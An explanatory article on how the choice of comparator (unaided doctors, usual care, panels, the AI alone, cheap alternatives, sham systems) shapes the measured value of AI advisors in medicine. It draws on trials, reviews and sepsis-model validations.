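# Choosing what to compare an AI advisor against: baselines in medical decision support, uplift studies and oversight assistance

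## What does it mean to say that an AI advisor adds value?

An AI advisor is a computer system that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include software that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, a chatbot that a doctor consults about a rash, and a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail. In medicine, such systems are called clinical decision support, and they have become common. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

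An advisor adds value if decisions turn out better with it than they would have without it. A study can count how often doctors are right when they have the AI, but the researchers have to choose what "without it" means. The doctor might work from memory, with her usual websites and handbooks, or with a colleague. The comparison might also be with the AI's answer alone, with no doctor involved. The comparator is whatever a study or argument compares the assisted decisions with, and changing it can change the size of the measured value or even turn a gain into a loss. The same problem comes up in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, which measure "uplift" (how much access to an AI system changes what people can do), and in studies of whether AI helps people supervise other AI.

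### The same case, with the advisor and without it

Statisticians have a standard way of writing this down, the potential-outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. Take one patient and one doctor. Let Y(1) equal 1 if the doctor would decide correctly with the AI's advice and 0 if she would decide wrongly. Let Y(0) be the same thing without the advice. The effect of the AI on this case is

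Y(1) − Y(0),

which is +1 if the AI turns a wrong decision into a right one, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Before the doctor decides, Y(1) and Y(0) are both possible. Once she has decided with the AI's help, Y(1) is a fact and Y(0) is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same decision without the AI. Nobody can ever observe Y(0). *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* works through the same reasoning for a vaccine and uses the usual name for this obstacle, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

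A study can estimate only the average of the AI's effects on individual cases. Suppose chance alone decides which cases get the AI's advice. The two groups are then what Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, calls exchangeable, meaning that the cases without advice go, on the whole, the way the advised cases would have gone without it, and vice versa. The difference between the two groups' success rates therefore estimates the average effect. In a small trial, however, one group can get harder patients by chance, which makes the estimate less accurate.

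The average effect also hides how many decisions the AI improved and how many it made worse. If doctors get 750 of 1,000 cases right without the AI and 820 right with it, the average effect is 7 percentage points. The AI could have produced that result by correcting 70 decisions and harming none, or by correcting 200 and causing 130 new errors. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes how decision-makers can differ in their responses to an AI when the decision is yes or no. The AI can recommend yes, recommend no or stay silent, and a decision-maker has a potential decision for each of these, which makes eight possible patterns. For example, a doctor might decide the same way whatever the AI recommends, or might copy its recommendation. The pattern may also depend on the rule behind the recommendations, so two equally accurate advisors may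 not be equally valuable.

Randomisation also requires that the treatment of one case not affect the outcome of another. Höfler's example of a violation is influenza, where immunising some people protects others. With AI advisors, the likely violation comes from learning. A doctor who learns something from the AI on Monday applies it to an unassisted case on Tuesday, which shrinks the measured difference.

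In some fields, nobody can tell whether a given decision was right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges were shown a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score came with a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The court learns whether an arrestee released on a signature comes back and stays out of trouble, but if the judge demands cash, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done if released on a signature. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown, with or without the score.

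The researchers can still estimate the difference between the two error rates. The number of arrestees on whom the judge imposed cash bail needlessly equals the number who would have behaved well on release, minus the number whom the judge released and who behaved well. Court records contain the second number. The first is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same share of cases, on average, in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. In their interim data, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, so the advice changed some decisions, but the error rate did not change.

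That result is also a reason not to infer an advisor's value from the quality of its advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal would reduce expected loss for someone who used it optimally, compared with the best decision possible without it. This value is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore the signal. But a trial measures what real users do, and they sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice, which can leave them worse off than if they had no advisor.

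### Reference standard, control condition and baseline

Calculating the success rates above requires knowing the right answer, which a study gets from its reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. A gold standard would be a reference standard that makes no errors. A study should score assisted doctors, unassisted doctors and the AI against the same reference standard.

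The control condition is the comparison group within a single study, and its results stand in for the counterfactual. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed people running uplift trials, distinguish it from the baseline. They use "baseline" to mean the reference point for interpreting the size of an effect across studies or over time.

For example, nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 fictional patients in a Google Research study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The share of plans that fully met the grading criteria was 50.5% without AI and 70.0% with AI recommendations. The reference standard is the set of grading criteria, which the researchers derived from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The control condition is the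 doctors' work without AI. If a hospital manager asks whether 19.5 points is a lot compared with what last year's software achieved, that software is the baseline, even though the study didn't test it.

Changing the reference standard changes everyone's scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. Bergamaschi and colleagues measure agreement with published guidance, so a doctor who departs from it for good reason scores lower. They acknowledge that clinicians often have such reasons, for example when a patient has several illnesses or strong wishes. They also built 731 scenarios around points on which the American and international editions of the guidance differ, so a plan can pass under one edition and fail under the other. If the AI favours American practice, its measured value will depend on which edition is used for scoring.

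Problems also arise when the same people serve as both the reference standard and the comparator. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated every plausible action for each case, and those ratings determined the scores. If the study had also compared the AI against a panel of the same three physicians, the panel would have scored nearly perfectly because its answers would have been graded against its own ratings.

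"Baseline" is also used more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two uses that researchers confuse: a control group without AI, and a measurement of the same participants before they received it. The earlier measurement cannot replace the control group, because a doctor who answers alone and then again after reading the AI's advice has also had a second look at the case, which may help by itself. The word has another sense in decision theory, where the "rational baseline" in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who receives no signal about the case. This score may be well below what any working doctor achieves.

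### What an AI advisor can be compared with

In principle anything that could produce the decision will do as a comparator. In practice the candidates come down to these:

- The raw data, meaning the scan, test results or patient record that the AI itself started from.
- An unaided expert, who has the case in front of her and her own memory.
- An expert with her usual tools, which include the reference works, software, colleagues and time that she normally has. Medical researchers call this usual care.
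- A second expert, who reads the same case independently or whom the first one asks.
- A panel, or some other aggregator. An aggregator is a rule that combines several judgments into one, such as a majority vote or a weighted average.
- The AI alone. Its output stands as the decision and no human changes it.
- Earlier AI, such as last year's model or the program the clinic already runs.

The labels given to control groups are less specific than they seem. *Systematic review of the effects of care* covers 27 studies of care with and without prediction rules (formulas that turn a few findings into a diagnosis or a risk). Eighteen of them described the control group as "clinicians' assessment" or "usual care", but what those terms covered varied.

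Drug researchers have long faced this choice. They can test a new drug against a placebo or against an older drug that already works. Höfler points out that the two designs estimate different effects, so a large benefit in one trial and a small benefit in the other do not contradict each other.

### One result and four differences

In this invented example, a hospital tests an AI advisor on whether patients have a certain disease. Doctors who use it are right in 82% of cases. The hospital also measures four alternatives on the same kind of cases.

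| Comparator (all figures invented) | Right | Assisted doctors (82%) minus comparator | Decision that the difference informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 70% | +12 points | Whether to supply the tool where doctors have nothing else to consult |
| Doctors with their usual references | 75% | +7 points | Whether to buy the tool for an ordinary clinic |
| Majority vote of three doctors | 84% | −2 points | Whether to hire more readers instead |
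| AI alone | 87% | −5 points | Whether to automate |

The assisted doctors and their results are the same in every row. Someone selling the advisor could cite the first row and a critic could cite the last, and both would be reporting the trial accurately.

The relevant figure for a hospital considering the tool is +7, because its doctors already have their references, which account for 5 of the 12 points in the first row. Seven points means 70 more correct answers per thousand patients, which the hospital can weigh against the price. The +12 would matter to a remote clinic with no references on site or online, if the AI could run there.

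The third row concerns staffing. Where three doctors already vote on each case, replacing the vote with one assisted doctor would lower accuracy by 2 points and free two doctors for other work. Where a hospital can barely find one doctor per case, the −2 is correct but not useful. If three doctors are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least two are right is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84.4%, which is about the 84% given for the vote. Real doctors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult patients, so a real vote would probably gain less.

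The last row bears on whether to automate the decision. A doctor who always copied the AI would score 87%, so these doctors are overruling it too often or in the wrong places. Doctors do better with the tool than without it, which is usually called augmentation, but there is no synergy, which would require them to beat the AI alone as well. The five-point gap is a reason to take the doctor out of the decision, but hardly a sufficient one, because the score treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equal mistakes.

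Choosing a comparator to fit the decision has a precedent in research on medical tests. *Targeted test evaluation* advises researchers to settle first what role a new test will have: an add-on after the existing test, a replacement for it, a triage step that determines who gets it, or the start of a new pathway. An AI that decides by itself is a replacement, while one that advises doctors is closest to an add-on. The natural comparison for an AI advisor is therefore with the same doctors working without it under otherwise the same conditions.

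Few studies report several of these differences side by side, but Wu and colleagues' study comes close. They recruited 101 generalist physicians and gave each of them six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. On two cases the physicians had internet search and reference works but no AI, on two they had a chat window with the model GPT-5.4, and on two they could use whatever they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. Some physicians never used the AI they were offered, so strictly the trial measured the value of offering the tool. The assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

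Wu and colleagues added a comparator that the invented example lacks, a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. Inaction carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Following an AI model's advice exactly carried it in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Even the worst model was therefore safer than inaction, though its advice carried that potential more than eight times as often as the best model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the question to ask is "compared with what?", and they have in mind patients who cannot get to a specialist. But doing nothing is a weak comparator, because every case began with a doctor who was already looking after the patient and had written to a colleague. That doctor would probably have done something better than nothing while waiting for the reply.

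## How do medical trials choose what to compare a new tool with?

Drug researchers have argued about weak comparators for decades, and medicine now has rules about them. The most basic rule is ethical. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the standard checklist for trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial starts), says the comparator should not deprive participants of an available effective treatment. Beyond that, the choice depends on what the researchers want to find out.

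### Placebos, rival treatments and usual care

A placebo is an inert imitation of a treatment. Patients who take one have the same doctors and the same hope of getting better as patients who take the drug, so a difference between the two groups comes from the drug itself. But a doctor can't use that difference to decide whether to switch from the drug she prescribes now. For that she needs a trial with an active comparator, which is another treatment that people believe works. Such trials usually need more patients, because two working drugs tend to differ less from each other than from a placebo. Many are designed only to show non-inferiority, meaning the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. This can mislead if the old treatment does nothing, because a useless new treatment would then pass too.

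Software can be an ineffective comparator too. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a trial in 28 primary care clinics that compared a carefully redesigned prescribing alert with the alert that the clinics' record-system vendor offers to all its customers. By the time of a planned interim analysis, the vendor's alert had not changed any prescribing, so improving on it was no harder than improving on no alert. The comparison was still fair in one sense, because the researchers set up the vendor's alert the way hospitals commonly do and made no changes to handicap it.

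In an add-on design, everyone keeps the existing treatment, and researchers randomly assign some people to also get the new one. This shows what the new treatment adds, but not whether it could replace the old one. Most trials of AI advisors use this design.

Most trials of a new tool compare it with usual care. In *Methodological approaches and author-reported limitations in evaluation studies of digital health technologies*, a review covering cancer, diabetes and heart disease, 60% of randomised trials gave the control group usual care, 27% gave it an alternative intervention and 13% put it on a waiting list. A trial's result is useful to a clinic only if the usual care in the trial resembles the clinic's own, and readers often can't check this. *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials* (Dawson, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examined 83 protocols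 and found that they varied greatly in how much detail they gave about usual care.

A trial in Kenya shows why the description of usual care matters. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Half had an AI advisor, running on GPT-4o, built into the electronic patient record. The others used the same record system without the advisor and kept their normal sources of information. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit. Agweyu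 and colleagues point out that the company running the clinics already audits its staff's work and gives them feedback, which probably left less for the AI to improve. Usual care in a clinic without audits would be a weaker comparator, and the same advisor might do more good there.

Usual care can also include an older program that does the same job. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in four Korean hospitals that already use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. The hospitals switch one after another to an AI that predicts cardiac arrest. The researchers rejected a control group with a sham device or no monitoring, partly because withholding standard monitoring would be unethical. They also wanted to measure how much the AI improves on the care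 it would replace, following a principle from the American Heart Association. They set each hospital's threshold so that the AI would raise about as many alerts as the existing system, because otherwise any benefit might come from more alerts rather than better ones. They expect results in 2027.

The Korean protocol also cites a Cochrane review which found that conventional warning scores may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests and deaths. The standard of care may therefore be a weak baseline, even when a trial must use it for ethical reasons.

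### The cheap alternative

Health technology assessment is the work of advising a health system on whether a drug or device is worth its price. In England this is the job of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which has a standard set of methods called the reference case. NICE compares a new technology with established practice in the National Health Service and measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The result is an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

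(cost of the new option − cost of the alternative) ÷ (QALYs with the new option − QALYs with the alternative).

When there are several alternatives, analysts rank them by cost, drop those that offer poor value whatever the budget, and compare each remaining option with the next cheaper one. An invented example shows what happens when analysts leave out an alternative.

| Option (all figures invented) | Extra cost per 1,000 patients | QALYs gained per 1,000 patients |
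|---|---|---|
| Current care | £0 | 0 |
| Printed checklist | £20,000 | 8 |
| AI advisor | £200,000 | 10 |

Compared with current care, the AI costs £200,000 and gains 10 QALYs, or £20,000 per QALY. A health service willing to pay £25,000 per QALY would buy the AI on that comparison. But the checklist gains 8 QALYs for £20,000, or £2,500 per QALY. Compared with the checklist, the AI costs another £180,000 and gains only 2 more QALYs, or £90,000 per QALY, so the health service should buy the checklist instead.

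A perfectly run trial that compared the AI only with current care could still lead to a bad purchase, because nobody had thought of the checklist or had a reason to test it.

Economic studies of AI leave such options out. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence interventions for musculoskeletal disorders of the spine* reviews a mixed group of studies. Some compared the technology with usual care. The studies built on mathematical models commonly compared it with no screening or no intervention.

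The alternative to a new tool can be very simple. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, built an AI that recommends prescriptions for patients with complications after surgery. One test measured how many of the drugs that doctors went on to prescribe were among the system's top ten suggestions. A fixed list of the most common prescriptions did just as well. On a second measure, which accounted for how common each drug was, the AI did 12% better than the list. The AI's score alone would not have shown readers that a fixed list could nearly match it.

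### Weak rivals

Researchers can also choose the right alternative but give it in a form that puts it at a disadvantage. In a drug trial, the easiest way to do this is through the dose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes how the new drug looks more effective than it is if the older drug's dose is too low, and easier to tolerate if that dose is high enough to cause extra side effects.

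The best-known evidence on how the choice of comparator affects results comes from psychiatry. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They called their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, three findings that can't all be true. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug. Heres and colleagues named the choice of doses as one possible source of the bias, along with the selection of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results, so the 90% can't be attributed to weak comparators alone.

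It is harder to establish how often trials in general use an unfair comparator, because somebody has to judge each case. It is easier to count how many protocols explain their choice of comparator. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites two samples of protocols from 2016 in which 76% and 83% did so, though an explanation doesn't guarantee that the choice was good. Doctors are not a reliable safeguard either. In a study of hypothetical decisions about a rheumatoid arthritis trial, around half of the doctors said they would enrol a patient even though they considered the comparator inappropriate.

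Chatbot trials can also use weak controls. According to *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026), researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a control as limited as minimal educational material. Some of the measured benefit may then come from having something to talk to. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a pilot study that tested this. A chatbot built for mental health reduced symptoms of depression more than questionnaires alone did, but a general-purpose language model with no special structure reduced them by a comparable amount, so the study gave little evidence that the special design helped.

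### What guidelines and regulators require

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items that every trial protocol should contain. Researchers have to explain why they chose their comparator, and if it is usual care, they should describe what that care consists of. A companion checklist, CONSORT, covers reports of finished trials. Both have had AI extensions since 2020, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which deal mostly with the AI itself: the version used, its input data, its output, and how that output affected decisions.

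*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) works through a list of 14 CONSORT-AI items, none of which concerns the choice of comparator. The paper breaks the items down into detailed questions, and the control group appears in only two of them, both times with the qualification "if relevant". One is about how poor-quality data were handled, the other about how people used the results. A trial could therefore compare an AI advisor with doctors who had no reference works, report this clearly, and satisfy every item.

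DECIDE-AI, a third guideline, covers the stage before large trials, when a hospital first tries an AI on real patients at small scale. Vasey, who led its development, reports that 151 experts took part and that the finished guideline has 27 items. Studies at this stage don't need a control group, so the guideline can't be used to decide what one should contain.

Ko and colleagues also found that reports of generative AI trials often don't follow existing reporting rules. Of 74 reports, 12.2% cited CONSORT-AI and 23% fully reported the AI's version. Without the exact version, researchers can't easily test a new advisor against last year's. Ko and colleagues propose an extension for generative AI that would also cover the hidden instructions and settings behind a chatbot, which would help people reproduce a comparator but not choose one.

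Most medical devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows the regulator that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device is therefore compared with an older one, and clearance does not mean that doctors decide better with the new device than without it. European law requires manufacturers to consider the alternative treatments available, but it doesn't generally oblige them to run a randomised trial against those alternatives. Some advisors fall outside regulation altogether. Kenya's national regulator, for example, decided that the advisor in the Kenyan trial was not within its remit.

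### What AI trials have used

In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. Most of them, 58, compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it, and 46 of these found a significant improvement on their main measure. Another 20 compared an AI system with routine care, and 16 found an improvement. Only eight compared the AI alone with clinicians. Three found the AI better, three found it no worse, one found no significant difference and one found it worse.

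Han and colleagues warn that unpublished failures probably inflate the success rate of about 80%. They cite a registry search that found 627 trials of AI technologies, only nine of which were readily identifiable as published. About half of the 86 trials measured detection or diagnostic performance rather than what happened to patients.

The category "clinicians without AI" may include clinicians who had other software. Chen, Wilson and colleagues checked for this in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (2024), which covered 106 randomised trials of decision support built into patient records, most of it simple alerts. Only six reports mentioned whether other decision support was in use at the site. In 47 trials, the new tool also came with extras such as staff education or regular feedback. Where only the intervention group received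 the training, the trial measured the combined effect of training and software.

Colonoscopy provides more than a third of the evidence in Han and colleagues' review, and 29 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology had a favourable result. But a more recent trial used an unusually strong comparator, specialists at expert centres with high-definition equipment. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that AI did not significantly improve these specialists' detection rate in patients with an inherited risk of bowel cancer. The patients were also different, so the trial can't show that the doctors' skill explains the result, but we would expect this result if AI mainly catches what less practised doctors would miss.

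### Separating the advice from the alert

An alert gives the doctor information, but it also interrupts her, and it may make her more careful simply because she knows that a computer is monitoring her work. Researchers can use several kinds of control to separate these effects.

The simplest comparison is with a control group in which the system runs but hides its alerts. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, a warning popped up when a prescriber opened the order screen for a patient who had acute kidney injury and was taking certain drugs. For control patients, the system logged the alert without displaying it. The researchers could then compare patients whose alerts were displayed with patients whose alerts were only logged. Without the log, they might have compared sick patients with the whole ward.

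That trial randomised patients, so doctors could apply what they learned from the warnings to control patients. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes a design that reduces this problem by randomising clinicians, so that each one either always or never saw the alerts. Silent output can also help with scoring. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the AI produced suggestions for the unassisted cases too, so the judges marking the diagnoses couldn't tell from the presence of a suggestion whether the doctor had seen one.

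In a silent trial, unlike a trial with a silent control group, nobody sees the AI's output. Its purpose is to measure how accurate the AI is in the place where a hospital intends to use it. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, there are no formal guidelines for this kind of test. A silent trial can reveal a bad model before it does any harm, but it can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with a good one.

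*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) summarises a trial of an AI that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicted which patients were at high risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients under 39 physicians and randomised, patient by patient, whether the physician received the AI's report and warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI had classified as high risk, whose hazard of death was 31% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). The researchers could make that comparison only because the AI had classified the control patients' recordings too.

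This design still doesn't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the interruption. Perhaps the physician would have gone back to the bedside after any message that a patient might die. To find out, researchers would have to send equally alarming messages about patients picked at random, which would waste staff time and be hard to justify to an ethics committee.

Delaying an alert is easier to defend than faking one, since every ward eventually gets it. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes this design for SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts on 45 wards in five hospitals. The alert ran in the background on every ward and became visible on five more wards at a time, over ten two-month periods. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), deaths in hospital within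 90 days were significantly lower with the visible alert. Because the control periods mostly come earlier in this design, anything else that changes over time can distort the result. During SCREEN, some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients, and the statisticians had to allow for such changes.

The alert in SCREEN used a simple bedside score, with no machine learning. If a company now tested an AI sepsis alert against no alert, the measured benefit would include whatever the simple score can already achieve.

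A sham system is the closest thing to a placebo for an AI tool. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used one because earlier trials had let doctors know when the AI was on, and a doctor who knows that may search differently. They showed the output of either the real system or a sham on a second monitor that only an observer could see. The observer reported the alerts, and neither the doctor nor the patient knew which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 34% of patients with the real system and 28% with the sham. Both groups had the same reason to believe an AI was present, so that belief can't explain the difference.

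Comparing a tool with a sham can show that its advice has an effect, but not whether a reminder to look carefully would work as well. In *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested such a reminder in 1,076 patients at a hospital in Wuhan. Their AI drew a box around suspected growths. The reminder was a gauge that showed how fast the doctor was withdrawing the colonoscope, because withdrawing it too quickly leaves parts of the bowel unseen. Doctors examined each patient with the AI, the gauge, both or neither, and the table gives the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma.

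| | No speed gauge | Speed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boxes | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| AI boxes | 21.3% | 30.6% |

The AI added 6.5 percentage points compared with using neither device. It was 3.3 points behind the gauge, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a hospital that could afford only one device would have no reason from this trial to prefer the AI. Adding the AI to the gauge gained 6.1 points, which was not statistically significant but was close to the AI's gain without the gauge. Most likely, the two devices catch different mistakes and the trial was too small to confirm it.

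The AI boxes alone made no visible difference to how often doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths. Doctors found them in 5 of 271 patients with neither device, 5 of 268 with the boxes alone, 11 of 269 with the gauge alone and 14 of 268 with both. These numbers are small, but a trial without the gauge would have given no evidence that slowing the doctor down might matter more than marking possible growths on the screen.

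## Does the AI add anything to the data and to what clinicians already suspect?

Trials take years, so researchers usually test a prediction model on hospital records first. They check how well its scores separate patients who later had an outcome, such as death or an infection, from patients who didn't. They usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

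The AUC therefore compares a model with guessing. But doctors don't guess, and hospital records contain many signs of what they already think. A model can score well by using those signs without telling the doctors anything new.

### Models that learn from doctors' orders

Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain and the doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. A model trained on past records can learn that patients who get this test are more likely to be having a heart attack, whatever the result. Its prediction will often be right, but the doctor ordered the test because she already suspected a heart attack.

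The troponin example comes from *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which uses the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries that exist because a clinician decided to do something. The paper also cites a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour survive less often, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. Somebody was worried enough to order a blood test in the middle of the night, and that worry predicts survival better than the test result does.

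The researchers tested how well a model could perform with such data, using billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records list the tests, drugs and procedures from the first day of each admission, but not test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers trained a neural network on these records and basic facts such as age, insurance and type of admission, then compared it with a published model that had used complete electronic records.

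| Outcome | AUC, billing records | AUC, complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

According to *Behind the paper*, the researchers' own summary, the billing model had about 120 pieces of information per patient and the other model had about 217,000. The billing model's data also covered less time. If a patient arrived at 11:30 pm, its data covered half an hour of care, whereas the other model's data always covered 24 hours.

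This doesn't prove that the model with complete records was copying doctors. The two models were tested on different patients, and two models can reach similar AUCs in different ways. A simpler model without any first-day orders captured most of the predictive signal, so part of the accuracy comes from facts like age. The gap for deaths is larger than it looks, because 0.89 is more than twice as far from a perfect score as 0.95. The study is more useful for the baseline it proposes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first beat one that uses only data on what clinicians did.

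A model that fails this test could do harm. For example, a doctor might order a test because she fears a serious illness, then drop the idea when the result comes back normal. The model may still rate the patient as high risk because she ordered the test. If she takes that rating as new evidence, she may order more tests to find the cause, when the rating only reflects her earlier worry. The same model could still help a hospital administrator plan beds and staff, since an administrator doesn't know what every doctor suspects.

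### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many American hospitals, released a model that updates every patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection.

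In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every prediction up to the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) similarly reports that, before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model assigned higher risk scores to only 53% of the patients who got sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

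Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The study measured the model's accuracy twice, first up to the onset of sepsis and then only up to when clinicians seemed to recognise it. Recognition was dated from the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture of body fluid or a lactate test (which doctors use to judge how severe an infection is). The lead times in the table are medians for the patients the model correctly flagged.

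| Health system | AUC before onset | AUC before recognition | Lead time before onset | Lead time before recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUC falls by at most 0.03, so version 2's predictions clearly depend on more than doctors' orders. How much warning it gives depends on the hospital. In Oregon, the apparent lead time shrinks by two thirds when it is measured against clinicians' first orders, and a quarter of the correct alerts gave essentially no warning. The median lead times also exclude the patients the model missed, who made up 40% of sepsis cases at the threshold the researchers chose. An order is also a late sign of suspicion, because a doctor may have been worried about the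 patient for some time before placing it.

The comparison with clinicians is hard to interpret because staff could see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics immediately, its measured lead time is only a few minutes, even though it worked as intended. Alerts may also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case, which would inflate the measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using version 1, so there was no period without alerts to compare with.

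The other problem is the study's reference standard, which counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a septic patient whom nobody ever treats, the study counts that as a false alarm. The model can therefore get credit for flagging sepsis earlier than the doctors, but never for catching a case they missed, which would arguably be its most valuable contribution.

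Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first problem by running version 2 silently at a Boston-area hospital group. Its AUC was 0.89 and didn't fall when they kept only predictions from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics. It dropped to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate test. The drop suggests that the model had been relying on doctors' suspicions, but these may explain only part of it. A second measure, which reflects how many of the flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, probably because the remaining patients were a sicker group, in which sepsis is both more common and harder to pick out.

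### Why a high AUC can mean little

Even a model that ignores doctors' orders can get a high AUC without adding to what doctors already know, because many comparisons between patients are easy. Most people in an emergency department plainly don't have sepsis. In the Boston-area data, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department without being admitted. The AUC was 0.89 over all patients but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. A doctor can already see that a man with a sprained ankle is at lower risk than a feverish woman of 80. She might need software to judge which of two feverish women of 80 is at higher risk, but those comparisons make up only a small part of the AUC.

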